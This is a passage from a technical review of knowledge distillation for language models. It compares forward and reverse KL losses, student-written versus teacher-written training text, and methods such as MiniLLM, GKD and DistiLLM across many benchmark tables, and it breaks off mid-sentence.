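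The five test sets were 500 held-out Dolly prompts, 252 user-oriented instructions from Self-Instruct, 80 difficult questions used to evaluate the chatbot Vicuna, and thousands of prompts each from Super-Natural Instructions and Unnatural Instructions. Students answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1. Their responses were scored with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a response and a reference answer share in the same order, with gaps allowed. On the first three test sets, GPT-4 also rated the student's response and the reference answer from 1 to 10. The GPT-4 score is the student's total rating as a percentage of the reference answers' total.

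These are the GPT-4 scores on Dolly for all but the smallest student:

| Student | SFT | Supervised KD | SeqKD | MiniLLM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 340M | 51.9 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 52.2 | 58.4 |
| GPT-2, 760M | 50.7 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| OPT, 1.3B | 52.6 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 60.7 | 70.3 |
| OPT, 2.7B | 55.4 | 60.5 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 67.9 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
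| LLaMA, 7B | 73.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student, supervised KD barely improved on SFT and SeqKD did worse than SFT, while MiniLLM closed nearly half the gap to the teacher. This student is the most favorable case for MiniLLM. Averaged over the six students in the table, supervised KD added 1.5 points to SFT, SeqKD added 0.5 and MiniLLM added 4.4.

MiniLLM's lead tended to be larger on prompts unlike the training data. On Super-Natural Instructions, the same OPT student had a ROUGE-L of 23.1 with SFT, 21.9 with supervised KD, 21.4 with SeqKD and 28.6 with MiniLLM. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 Self-Instruct prompts, volunteers preferred the MiniLLM version of LLaMA-7B to every baseline and judged it about as good as the teacher.

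### How MiniLLM trains a student

MiniLLM minimizes the reverse KL between whole responses. The student writes responses during training, and its weights follow the policy gradient, a formula from reinforcement learning:

gradient of the loss = −E over y from q of Σₜ (Rₜ − 1) ∇ log q(yₜ | cₜ)

Rₜ = Σₛ log (p(yₛ | cₛ) / q(yₛ | cₛ)), summed from s = t to the end of the response

The logarithm acts as a reward for token s, and it is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Rₜ adds up the rewards from token t onward, so a token becomes more likely if the teacher favors both the token and the text that follows it. The −1 has no effect on average.

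This sum supplies the long-range effect that simpler methods leave out. In the earlier two-city example, suppose the teacher produces a wrong pair 1% of the time and the student's second word is "York" 60% of the time, whatever came first. The average reward for the second word is −1.18 after "New" and −2.09 after "Los". Training therefore makes "New" more likely, which in turn favors "York", and the student ends up producing "New York" almost every time.

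One sampled response gives a very noisy estimate of Rₜ. Gu and colleagues reduced the noise with single-step decomposition, which separates the reward for the current token from Rₜ₊₁, the total for later tokens. The average reward for the current token is the negative reverse KL at that position, which can be computed exactly by summing over the vocabulary. Only the contribution of later tokens then depends on the sample.

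The objective also favors short responses, because the average reward at every position is zero or negative. If the teacher gives an empty response 1% of the time, a student that always gives one has a reverse KL of log 100, or about 4.6. A student that writes good 200-token answers, with a reverse KL averaging only 0.05 per token, has a total of 10, so the student that gives only empty responses has the lower loss. MiniLLM counters this with length normalization, which divides Rₜ₊₁ by the number of tokens it covers.

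In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues sampled each training token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities to steer small students away from repetitive text that the teacher rated highly. They corrected for the teacher's influence on sampling by weighting each token by the ratio of its student probability to its mixture probability. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over all tokens so far, but that makes the estimates too noisy, so they used only the current token's ratio. The training text is therefore close to on-policy, but not entirely.

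Before distillation, the student gets a short round of supervised fine-tuning. During distillation, it also continues next-token training on a large collection of web pages and other documents. None of the baselines received this additional training.

### Ablations and degenerate text

Gu and colleagues removed the three techniques one at a time, using the smallest GPT-2 student:

| Version | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, Dolly test |
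|---|---|---|
| Complete MiniLLM | 27.4 | 24.6 |
| Without single-step decomposition | 27.0 | 23.7 |
| Without teacher-mixed sampling | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Without length normalization | 17.4 | 14.7 |

SFT alone scored 23.3 on the test set, higher than the versions of the method that lacked teacher-mixed sampling or length normalization. Reverse KL still fell during training in these versions because the students learned to write short, repeated or meaningless strings to which the teacher assigned a high probability.

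When prompted for several words that could replace the asterisk in "we * to know", a LLaMA student trained without teacher mixing output only "We to know". When prompted to extract the attributes of a computer drive from its product title, it more or less repeated the title. The student trained with the full MiniLLM method listed eight words for the first prompt and seven attributes for the second, though it gave the drive's color as "980 PRO", which is the model name.

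These failures weaken the argument that reverse KL suits text generation because it keeps a student to text with high probability under the teacher, which can include bad text. MiniLLM's results depend on reverse KL together with two corrections that prevent the student from minimizing it by producing bad text.

### Accumulated error and calibration

Gu and colleagues used ExAccErr, the excess error caused by the student's own prefixes, to check whether MiniLLM reduced exposure bias. For the smallest GPT-2 student, ExAccErr kept growing with response length under the baselines, but under MiniLLM it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

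Lower exposure bias doesn't guarantee better answers. *Exploring and Enhancing the Transfer of Distribution in Knowledge Distillation* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports ExAccErr, a measure of exposure bias, for six ways of training the same student. It was 22.1% for SFT, 34.6% for supervised KD, 0.8% for MiniLLM and 11.8% for ImitKD, an earlier method that also trains on student-written text. Yet ImitKD had the lowest average ROUGE-L of the six, at 15.6, compared with 16.1 for SFT.

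Gu and colleagues tested the calibration of distilled LLaMA-7B students on sentence sentiment classification (SST2) and yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | SST2 accuracy | BoolQ accuracy | SST2 ECE | BoolQ ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised KD | 84.7% | 63.5% | 0.191 | 0.682 |
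| SeqKD | 66.5% | 62.8% | 0.243 | 0.681 |
| MiniLLM | 89.7% | 67.8% | 0.099 | 0.502 |
| Teacher | 93.0% | 74.5% | 0.025 | 0.356 |

Gu and colleagues suspect that forward KL made the baselines put high probability where the teacher puts almost none. But MiniLLM was also trained on ordinary text, which is a competing explanation. In a separate ablation, this additional training helped preserve accuracy on the same two tasks but made little difference to instruction following. The baselines might have kept more of their accuracy, and perhaps their calibration, with the same training.

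### Short answers and long ones

One analysis in the MiniLLM paper bears directly on the contrast between classifiers and text generators. Gu and colleagues divided the Super-Natural prompts by the length of the reference answer and measured each method's ROUGE-L relative to SFT. Supervised KD, SeqKD and MiniLLM scored about the same for references of at most five tokens, but MiniLLM scored higher than the other two for references of six tokens or more. They found the same pattern on Unnatural Instructions.

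Gu and colleagues explain that a prompt with a very short answer has few possible responses, so a small student can cover most of the teacher's modes and the direction of the KL hardly matters. The claim about the loss predicts this, since a five-token answer is similar to a class label. But exposure bias predicts the same pattern, because a short answer leaves little room for errors to accumulate. Differences between methods may also be hard to see because all of them scored poorly on the short-answer prompts. Gu and colleagues attribute the poor scores mainly to the long responses in the training data.

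The large differences on SST2 and BoolQ, where the whole answer is one word, also complicate the explanation. The two findings are compatible if the additional text causes these differences, but if reverse KL causes them, the loss does matter for short answers.

The main results for Super-Natural and Unnatural Instructions include only prompts with reference answers of at least 11 tokens. MiniLLM does best on this kind of prompt, so the benefit is likely to be smaller than these results show for a developer whose users mostly want short answers.

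### Problems with the scores

ROUGE-L is a questionable measure for prompts with many good answers, because it measures similarity to just one of them. ChatGPT wrote the reference answers for the Vicuna questions. On those questions, LLaMA-7B trained with MiniLLM scored higher on ROUGE-L than its teacher (20.7 against 19.4), but GPT-4 rated the teacher higher (65.1 against 64.1).

ROUGE-L and GPT-4 scores can rank training methods differently. In an additional experiment with GPT-J (6 billion parameters) as the teacher and GPT-2 (1.5 billion) as the student, switching from SFT to MiniLLM lowered the student's ROUGE-L on Dolly from 27.6 to 25.9 but raised its GPT-4 score from 58.4 to 59.6. Gu and colleagues also used ROUGE-L to choose training settings and the final version of each model, arguing that it tracks human judgment better than validation loss does.

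The decoding method may also have favored MiniLLM. Training with forward KL tends to leave a student less certain than its teacher, and sampling at a temperature of 1 shows the full effect of this uncertainty, which a user could reduce by lowering the temperature. When Agarwal and colleagues compared losses on news summaries, the differences in quality shrank as the sampling temperature fell and were small with greedy decoding. The published comparison doesn't show how much of MiniLLM's lead would remain at a temperature of, say, 0.5.

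Reverse KL could also have reduced the variety of the answers. Gu and colleagues found little sign of this in LLaMA-7B. Under MiniLLM, 99.0% of the four-word sequences in its answers to Dolly prompts were distinct, compared with 99.5% under SFT. That figure measures repetition across answers to different prompts, so a student could still score well if it gave nearly the same answer every time it saw a given prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that one correct response is enough for many applications.

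The small training set probably put the baselines at a disadvantage. Under the settings Gu and colleagues report, the student generates about 80,000 responses during MiniLLM training, more than six times the number of examples in the fixed dataset. A developer using SeqKD in practice would usually generate more teacher responses, or use more prompts, rather than train for 10 or 20 epochs on 12,500 examples.

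### GKD and the choice of training text

Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), introduced by Agarwal and colleagues, is simpler. At each training step, the student generates responses to a batch of prompts with probability λ. Otherwise, the responses come from a fixed dataset. The student and teacher both compute next-token probabilities at every position in these responses, and training reduces the average divergence between their distributions. GKD is the same as supervised KD when λ = 0 and the divergence is forward KL, and it is fully on-policy when λ = 1.

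Like most implementations, GKD omits the long-range part of the gradient, so its students, unlike MiniLLM's, can't learn to avoid a token based on what tends to follow it. However, this omission also removes the reward for ending a response early and the need for MiniLLM's three stabilizing techniques.

GKD works with any divergence. Besides forward and reverse KL, Agarwal and colleagues tried a generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each model with a mixture m of the two:

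JSD(β) = β KL(p || m) + (1 − β) KL(q || m), with m = βp + (1 − β)q

Because m is a mixture of both distributions, the divergence is always finite. Its gradients resemble those of forward KL when β is close to 0 and those of reverse KL when β is close to 1.

The students were T5 models from Google with 77, 250 and 800 million parameters, and the teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion. T5 has an encoder as well as a decoder, so these experiments test text generation but not decoder-only models. The teacher and students were first fine-tuned for each task: summarizing news articles from XSum, translating English to German, and solving the math problems in GSM8K step by step.

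Averaged over student sizes, on-policy GKD improved the students 2.1 times as much as the baseline distillation methods in summarization, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in math. Because these are ratios of improvements, they can make small differences look large. In translation, for example, the two smaller students started with BLEU scores of 25.6 and 27.0, while the teacher scored 28.0.

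These results come from on-policy GKD with forward KL for summarization and math, and with JSD(0.1), which is close to forward KL, for translation. The students did better than with supervised KD even though the loss was the same or similar, and the main difference was that they trained on their own text. This is the strongest evidence in either paper that the training text is the problem, and it shows that forward KL can work well for generated text. However, the students in this comparison used greedy decoding or beam search, which hides some of the harm that forward KL can do.

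Student-written text also helped a lot when data was scarce. The smallest student wrote better summaries after on-policy GKD on 5% of the XSum articles, with no human summaries, than after supervised KD on the whole dataset. On GSM8K, training only on the student's own solutions usually worked better than mixing in fixed ones. Training with text the student wrote along the way took about twice as much compute as training on a fixed dataset.

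### GKD on instructions

For instruction tuning, Agarwal and colleagues used FLAN2021, which has 5.36 million examples from 62 language tasks. They tested the student on two benchmarks that were not in the training data, the exam questions of MMLU and the 23 difficult tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The student started at 35.6% on MMLU and 31.3% on BBH, while the teacher scored 52.4% and 41%. On-policy GKD with reverse KL improved accuracy by about 1 point on MMLU and 2 points on BBH. It beat supervised KD and ImitKD, but most of the gap to the teacher remained. Agarwal and colleagues left out SeqKD because generating that much text with the teacher would have taken too much compute.

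Here reverse KL did much better than forward KL. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a mode-seeking student concentrates on the main intent of an instruction and ignores less relevant details. That would support MiniLLM's choice of loss, but the effect is surprising on these benchmarks. The student had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and an MMLU answer is a choice among four options. Based on MiniLLM's results for different response lengths, the direction of the KL should hardly matter for answers that short.

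### Earlier methods that changed one part at a time

Others had changed the training text or the loss before either group did. *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020) introduced ImitKD, which applies DAgger to sequence-to-sequence models, such as those for translation. The student trains partly on fixed text and partly on text it generates, and the loss at each token is still forward KL. ImitKD beat the usual baselines on several generation tasks, and the paper proposed applying it to large language models next.

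Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, focused on the loss. An f-divergence averages a function f of the ratio p/q over the student's distribution. Forward KL uses f(u) = u log u, and reverse KL uses f(u) = −log u. Their framework, f-distill, has four variants, each broken down into word-level losses. These variants outperformed earlier distillation methods on four datasets. Wen and colleagues recommend symmetric divergences, which stay the same when teacher and student are swapped.

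Agarwal and colleagues describe ImitKD and f-distill as special cases of GKD that use an equal mixture of fixed text and text generated by the student. For f-distill, they used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities. In translation, on-policy GKD's improvement was 53% larger than ImitKD's and 162% larger than f-distill's.

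### DistiLLM and a fairer rerun

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2024) argued in *DistiLLM* that training on student-generated text is slow and can be unreliable. Generating the text took up to 80% of the training time in their tests. A teacher model can also score unfamiliar text inaccurately, and they found cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned a lower loss to a short wrong answer than to a longer correct one.

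Their method starts with the fixed dataset and increases the share of student text only when the validation loss rises. It also stores the student's responses and reuses them. The loss is a skewed KL, which mixes a little of one distribution into the other before comparing them:

skew KL = KL(p || αp + (1 − α)q), with α = 0.1

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.0001, the ratio in forward KL is 5,000. In skewed forward KL it is about 10, so rare tokens cause less erratic updates. Skewed reverse KL applies the same idea in the other direction, and DistiLLM uses it by default.

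Ko and colleagues reran the Dolly experiment and gave every method the additional training on ordinary text that only MiniLLM had received originally. These are ROUGE-L scores for the smallest GPT-2 student:

| Loss and training text | Dolly | Self-Instruct | Super-Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, fixed text | 23.5 | 11.2 | 20.7 |
| JSD, fixed text | 24.3 | 12.0 | 25.1 |
| Forward KL with student text (ImitKD) | 21.6 | 10.9 | 19.9 |
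| JSD with student text (GKD) | 23.8 | 12.7 | 26.1 |
| DistiLLM | 26.4 | 13.1 | 28.2 |

Student-written text made the student worse on all three test sets with forward KL, but with JSD it helped on two and hurt only on Dolly. Changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the text in this experiment, especially on Super-Natural Instructions. Ko and colleagues also report that, by some measures, GKD and MiniLLM helped small students little or even harmed them. DistiLLM took 1.6 times as long to train as supervised KD, while the other methods took three to seven times as long.

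The differences were much smaller on single tasks. On English-to-German translation, a 0.2-billion-parameter T5 student scored 29.4 BLEU with supervised KD, 29.1 with SeqKD, 30.2 with GKD and 30.3 with DistiLLM. Supervised KD and SeqKD are still reasonable choices for a task that allows so little variation in the answer.

Rao and colleagues compared the methods too, as baselines for one of their own. Their averages over four instruction-following test sets look like this:

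| Student and teacher | SFT | Supervised KD | ImitKD | GKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120M from 1.5B | 16.1 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-2, 340M from 1.5B | 19.9 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 21.6 |
| GPT-2, 760M from 1.5B | 18.9 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| LLaMA, 1.1B from 7B | 18.8 | 19.9 | not tested | 23.0 |
| LLaMA, 68M from 13B | 8.8 | 8.7 | not tested | 8.8 |

Supervised KD again added little to SFT. GKD added two to four points for every student except the 68-million-parameter one, which no standard method helped much. A student that small probably writes such poor text that the teacher's feedback on it is of little use. Reverse KL on fixed text came within 0.6 points of GKD for the two larger GPT-2 students and the 1.1-billion-parameter LLaMA student, and it took a fraction of the training time.

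Rao and colleagues copied MiniLLM's original GPT-2 scores, which are about as good as GKD's. They left MiniLLM out of the LLaMA comparison because it did poorly in their setup without the additional training text. That result conflicts with Gu and colleagues' finding that the additional text hardly affects instruction following, and suggests that MiniLLM is harder to reproduce than GKD.

### DistiLLM-2 and more recent models

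GPT-2, OPT and the first LLaMA were already dated when many of these comparisons appeared, and 12,500 examples is very little for instruction tuning. *DistiLLM-2* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and 50,000 prompts from the UltraChat dataset. Its students had 1.5 to 2 billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned teachers had 7 to 9 billion.

DistiLLM-2 trains on two responses to each prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student. It applies skewed forward KL to the teacher's response, which raises the student's probability for text that is likely under the teacher. It applies skewed reverse KL to the student's response, which lowers the student's probability for text that is unlikely under the teacher. The second loss gets more weight as training proceeds. The student generates new responses before each epoch instead of at every step, which takes much less compute.

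The table shows how often GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini preferred a model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model, averaged over three instruction-following benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2-1.5B | Danube2-1.8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 30.3% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Supervised KD | 41.2% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| SeqKD | 41.8% | 40.1% | 50.3% |
| ImitKD | 43.3% | 39.0% | 49.6% |
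| GKD | 56.1% | 50.7% | 69.7% |
| DistiLLM | 56.4% | 52.4% | 70.3% |
| DistiLLM-2 | 58.7% | 56.5% | 74.8% |
| Teacher | 76.1% | 83.0% | 90.2% |

Supervised KD and SeqKD improved these students by 11 to 22 points. This does not necessarily contradict MiniLLM, which found that they add almost nothing over a student fine-tuned on human responses to the same prompts. This table has no such student, so much of the gain may come from training on any good responses. GKD's lead over SeqKD is more informative. It ranges from 11 to 19 points, so the advantage of the newer methods is not limited to old models or to ROUGE-L.

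The newer methods differed less from each other in math and programming, where answers can be scored with an answer key or a program instead of a judge. A Qwen2 math student with 1.5 billion parameters solved 25.6% of the problems in the MATH benchmark before distillation, 34.2% after GKD and 35.6% after DistiLLM-2. One programming student's average over two benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 64.6% with GKD and to 67.8% with DistiLLM-2. Ko and colleagues did not include supervised KD or SeqKD in these tests.

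Replacing the teacher's responses with better ones from stronger models, such as Llama 3, made the student worse, even though the rest of the method stayed the same. The proposed explanation is that forward KL works best on text to which the teacher assigns a high probability. If so, the choice of text and the choice of loss depend on each other.

### The combined changes in MiniLLM and GKD

MiniLLM differs from its supervised KD baseline in the loss, the source of the training text, the long-range part of the gradient and the use of additional ordinary text. It also drops the label loss, which made up half of the baseline's objective. Its lead over the baselines is therefore good evidence for the combination of changes but provides little evidence about reverse KL in particular.

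GKD's results with forward KL suggest that the training text matters, but ImitKD's poor results in other comparisons make that doubtful. ImitKD also combines forward KL with student-written text, yet it was usually worse than supervised KD in the Dolly reruns and averaged only 0.4 points better on the three recent models. GKD did far better in the same comparisons, where it typically used JSD.

The models and tasks may explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues got their good results with forward KL on students that had already learned one specific task, and they decoded greedily or with beam search. An instruction-following student can write a wider range of text that its teacher handles badly, and sampling at a temperature of 1 will sometimes pick the weak tokens over which forward KL spreads probability. ImitKD's results also come from researchers who used it as a baseline for their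 own methods and may have tuned it less carefully.

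## Experiments that separate the loss, the teacher's output and the training text

MiniLLM and its supervised KD baseline differ in both the loss and the training text, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. With a token-level loss, either can be changed without changing the other, so we can compare four students, one for each combination of forward or reverse KL with teacher-written or student-written text.

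With all four, researchers can change the loss while keeping the text the same, or the reverse. They can also test whether the effect of one depends on the other, for example whether student-written text helps only with reverse KL. Many papers still change several things at once. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) beat an older hidden-layer method by an average of 0.7 points on nine benchmarks, but it changed both the divergence and the set of matched activations.

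### All four combinations

In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters on math problems, using Qwen3 teachers with 4 and 8 billion. They ran each combination for 1,000 steps, once on the first 128 tokens of each response and once on up to 4,096. The table shows the students' accuracy, averaged over both teachers and four sets of test problems.

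| Training text | Loss | 128 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Forward KL | 30.7% | 31.7% |
| Teacher's | Reverse KL | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| Student's | Forward KL | 29.2% | 35.8% |
| Student's | Reverse KL | 34.5% | 36.5% |

Overall, reverse KL added 2.5 points and student-written text added 1.8, but which helped more depended on response length. At 128 tokens, reverse KL added 3.7 points. Student-written text helped with reverse KL but hurt with forward KL, so its average gain was almost zero. At 4,096 tokens, student-written text added 3.5 points and reverse KL only 1.2. Exposure bias would explain why student-written text matters more for long responses.

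The reverse-KL students trained on long responses rarely stopped generating text, and their entropy fell almost to zero, a serious defect that accuracy doesn't measure. On MATH500, those trained on their own text averaged about 8,190 tokens per response, with a limit of 8,192. The matching forward-KL students averaged 2,031 and 6,134 tokens. When students had several attempts at each problem, the forward-KL students solved slightly more problems on average, because their attempts varied more.

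Low entropy also made later training harder. Zhao and colleagues then trained the distilled students with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Of the two students that had learned from the 4-billion-parameter teacher on their own long responses, the one distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on MATH500, while the one distilled with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%. A mixture of the two losses that was mostly forward KL kept nearly all the accuracy of reverse KL without the runaway response length.

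The team also tried lengthening the responses gradually during reverse-KL training and stopping when entropy dropped too far. With the same teacher, this raised the student's MATH500 score from 47.4% to 61.4%. That gain is several times larger than any average difference in the table, so better schedules might change how the four combinations rank.

Training on student-written text also takes more computation than reusing saved teacher responses and probabilities. In a test with reverse KL and 128 tokens, the student trained on teacher-written text reached 38–40% on MATH500 with much less computation than the student trained on its own text.

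Two papers on instruction following contain the same four combinations. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* uses a Llama 3.2 teacher with 3 billion parameters and a student with 1 billion. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, use a GPT-2 teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a GPT-2 student with 120 million. Both papers use Dolly for training and average ROUGE-L over the five test sets from MiniLLM.

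| Student | Fixed text, forward KL | Fixed text, reverse KL | Student's text, forward KL | Student's text, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 22.9 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-2, 120M | 16.7 | 19.3 | 16.9 | 20.0 |

Reverse KL added roughly three to four points here, and student-written text added less than one. The smaller gain is uncertain. Luong and Chen, who also cowrote the first paper, report 27.2 instead of 26.7 for what appears to be the same Llama student trained on fixed text with reverse KL. The first paper also reports identical scores for another baseline with fixed and student-written text, which is probably a copying error.

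These results agree with what Zhao and colleagues found for short responses, since the Dolly experiments limited inputs to 512 tokens. They agree less well with GKD's large gains from student-written text on summaries and translations, which are also short. However, the models and decoding methods also differed.

### Why on-policy students have low entropy

Developers usually combine on-policy training with reverse KL, so either could be responsible when a student's answers lose variety. To separate the two, Zucchet and Linderman used the same Qwen3 student and training problems as Zhao and colleagues. They trained twelve students, one for each combination of three teachers (with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), two losses and two kinds of training text.

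They then measured the students' entropy on their own solutions to MATH500. Forward KL raised it and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and with both kinds of text. On-policy training left the student with slightly more entropy than off-policy training, but the loss had two to three times as large an effect. So the low entropy of on-policy students comes from reverse KL, not from training on their own text. They ran each combination only once, but the direction was the same in all of them.

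The entropy identity for forward KL requires a fixed distribution of prefixes, so it doesn't strictly apply to a student whose own text changes during training. The experiment suggests that the effect still occurs in that case. Zucchet and Linderman also measured entropy on a fixed set of teacher responses, where changes in the student's text could not affect the result. Forward KL again raised entropy and reverse KL lowered it.

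Higher entropy can make a student look worse than it is. At a sampling temperature of 1, forward KL lowered the students' accuracy, especially after training on their own text, while reverse KL raised it slightly. At a temperature of 0.6, with the least likely tokens excluded, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, compared with 42.9% before distillation. Zucchet and Linderman didn't tune the runs for accuracy and warn against using them to rank the losses.

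This supports the idea that sampling at a temperature of 1 contributed to ImitKD's poor results. ImitKD's combination of forward KL and student-written text gave the highest entropy of the four on the students' own solutions.

The prompt format may also produce misleading gains. Without any distillation, the Qwen3 student solved 42.9% of MATH500 with a plain prompt but only 14.9% with the teachers' chat format. Zhao and colleagues' forward-KL students scored 34–38% after training on 128-token responses, less than the undistilled student with a plain prompt. If Zhao and colleagues used the chat format, their students may have spent part of the training learning it. Zucchet and Linderman avoided this by giving teacher and student the same plain prompt. The teachers stayed accurate without the chat format but almost never stopped generating, so Zucchet and Linderman cut each response after its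 first boxed answer and added an end-of-text token.

### Whether both losses lead to the same student

Wu and colleagues expect the difference between forward and reverse KL to fade with training because both losses have the same optimum, but they say developers seldom train language models long enough for this to happen. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* argues in response that most students are too small to reach that optimum.

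Zhao and colleagues' results give some support to each side. As the number of training tokens per response rose from 128 to 4,096, the accuracy gap between the losses shrank from 3.7 points to 1.2, as Wu and colleagues would expect. But the gap in entropy grew, when it should have shrunk if both students were approaching the same teacher.

Wu and colleagues also proposed adaptive KL (AKL), which adds the two losses using weights that depend on the head of the teacher's distribution (its likely tokens) and the tail (its unlikely ones). They report that AKL beat their baselines on automatic metrics and in GPT-4's ratings. AKL did less well as a baseline in the reply, where a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters had an average ROUGE-L of 25.9 with AKL, 25.7 with forward KL and 27.3 with reverse KL. In *ToDi*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues chose the mixture separately for each token, because forward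 KL mainly raises tokens that the student underrates and reverse KL mainly lowers tokens that it overrates.

In *On LLM Knowledge Distillation*, an ICLR blog post, Cao and Kang (2025) found little difference between forward and reverse KL. They distilled a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters into one with 1.5 billion, using 20,000 conversations from UltraChat. The student's ROUGE-L was 34.6 with forward KL, 34.1 with reverse KL and 34.1 with SFT alone. However, half of each distillation loss was the SFT loss, which pulled both students toward the same reference responses. Distillation also barely improved on SFT in this setup, so the choice of direction could make little difference.

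Cao and Kang also trained a single-layer network with 64 outputs to copy another, and forward KL converged faster. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence* reported the opposite result in its simulation with 50,000 outputs. The two toy experiments differ in more than the number of outputs, but their conflicting results are a reason to doubt that findings from small vocabularies apply to large ones.

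Forward KL can also score better because of the metric researchers choose. In a pretraining test with a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher and a 546-million-parameter student, forward KL reached a cross-entropy of 2.42 on text and reverse KL reached 2.70. Cross-entropy favors forward KL, as does the validation loss of the Minitron models. In the two-city example, the reverse-KL student always gives a valid answer, but its cross-entropy is infinite because it gives "Los Angeles" zero probability. The forward-KL student has a cross-entropy of 1.39, although half its answers are nonsense.

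The reply's own method, diversity-aware reverse KL (DRKL), targets the overconfidence that reverse KL causes. Ordinary reverse KL weights the loss on the non-target tokens by the student's total probability for them, and DRKL replaces that weight with a constant, γ:

DRKL = KL(q_target || p_target) + γ × KL(q_rest || p_rest)

The first term compares only two numbers from each model, the probability of the target token and the total probability of all other tokens. The second rescales each model's probabilities for the other tokens to sum to 1, then compares the resulting distributions. The main experiments used γ = 0.5.

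| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | DRKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 25.7 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 22.9 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| OPT, 1.3B | 20.9 | 21.1 | 23.1 |

DRKL had the highest average ROUGE-L for all three students, although it beat reverse KL by only 0.4 points for two of them. To test whether the constant weight fully explained the gain, the researchers also multiplied the second part of ordinary reverse KL by 0.5 or 1.5, leaving the student's probability in the formula. Neither change helped the Llama student. DRKL made the answers only slightly more varied than reverse KL did. With DRKL, 62% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 60% for reverse KL and 76% for forward KL.

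### Temperature can reverse the ranking

Most of the comparisons above used a training temperature of 1. Luong and Chen tested higher values, dividing the logits of both teacher and student by T during training but sampling from the finished student at a temperature of 1. If dₖ is the student's logit for token k minus the teacher's, and p and q are the probabilities at temperature T, the gradients are

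Forward KL: (qₖ − pₖ) / T

Reverse KL: qₖ × (dₖ − average of d over q) / T²

Raising the temperature T flattens the teacher's probabilities, which are the target for forward KL. In the gradient of reverse KL, the teacher appears only in the differences between its logits and the student's, which don't depend on T. The temperature scales this whole gradient and changes how much weight each difference gets. At very high temperatures, both losses amount to matching logits, as Hinton and colleagues found for forward KL.

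The MNLI example shows why forward KL might gain more than reverse KL from a higher temperature. Raising T from 1 to 2 makes forward KL concentrate on contradiction, the label the student overrates most, and nearly ignore neutral. Reverse KL already does both at T = 1.

Luong and Chen trained students on fixed responses and tried six temperatures from 1.5 to 4. The table gives ROUGE-L averaged over the five instruction-following tests.

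| Student | Forward KL, T = 1 | Forward KL, best higher T | Reverse KL, T = 1 | Reverse KL, best higher T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 120M | 16.7 | 21.1 | 19.3 | 19.9 |
| OPT, 1.3B | 20.9 | 24.1 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 22.9 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 25.6 | 26.7 | 29.0 | 27.5 |

For GPT-2, raising the temperature moved forward KL from 2.7 points behind reverse KL to 1.2 points ahead. Forward KL also overtook reverse KL when the GPT-2 student trained on its own text, rising from 16.9 to 21.2 while reverse KL rose from 20.0 to 20.4. For OPT, forward KL led by only 0.3 ROUGE-L points after tuning, but Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, gave the tuned forward-KL student an average of 30.1 out of 100 and the tuned reverse-KL student 26.1.

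Luong and Chen's results for newer models don't support their conclusion that forward KL consistently beats reverse KL at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature again improved forward KL but made reverse KL worse, and reverse KL at T = 1 remained the best choice, by 1.1 points for Llama and 2.3 for Qwen3. The reason is unclear. The newer students had better pretraining than GPT-2 and OPT, and the training method also differed. Luong and Chen updated all the weights of GPT-2 and OPT but trained the newer students with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones.

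The experiments still weaken earlier evidence for reverse KL, much of which came from GPT-2 and OPT at a temperature of 1. A forward-KL baseline at that temperature may score several points below what it could achieve if the temperature were tuned. Muralidharan and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 worked best for their pruned models, but they judged by validation loss on text, not by the answers the models wrote.

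### Full probabilities, short lists and single tokens

Trainers who save space by keeping only the teacher's k most likely tokens (top-k) must decide what to do with the missing probability.

Suppose a teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among 200 other tokens. The trainer keeps the top three. With forward KL, a student that minimizes the loss would end up with the following probabilities:

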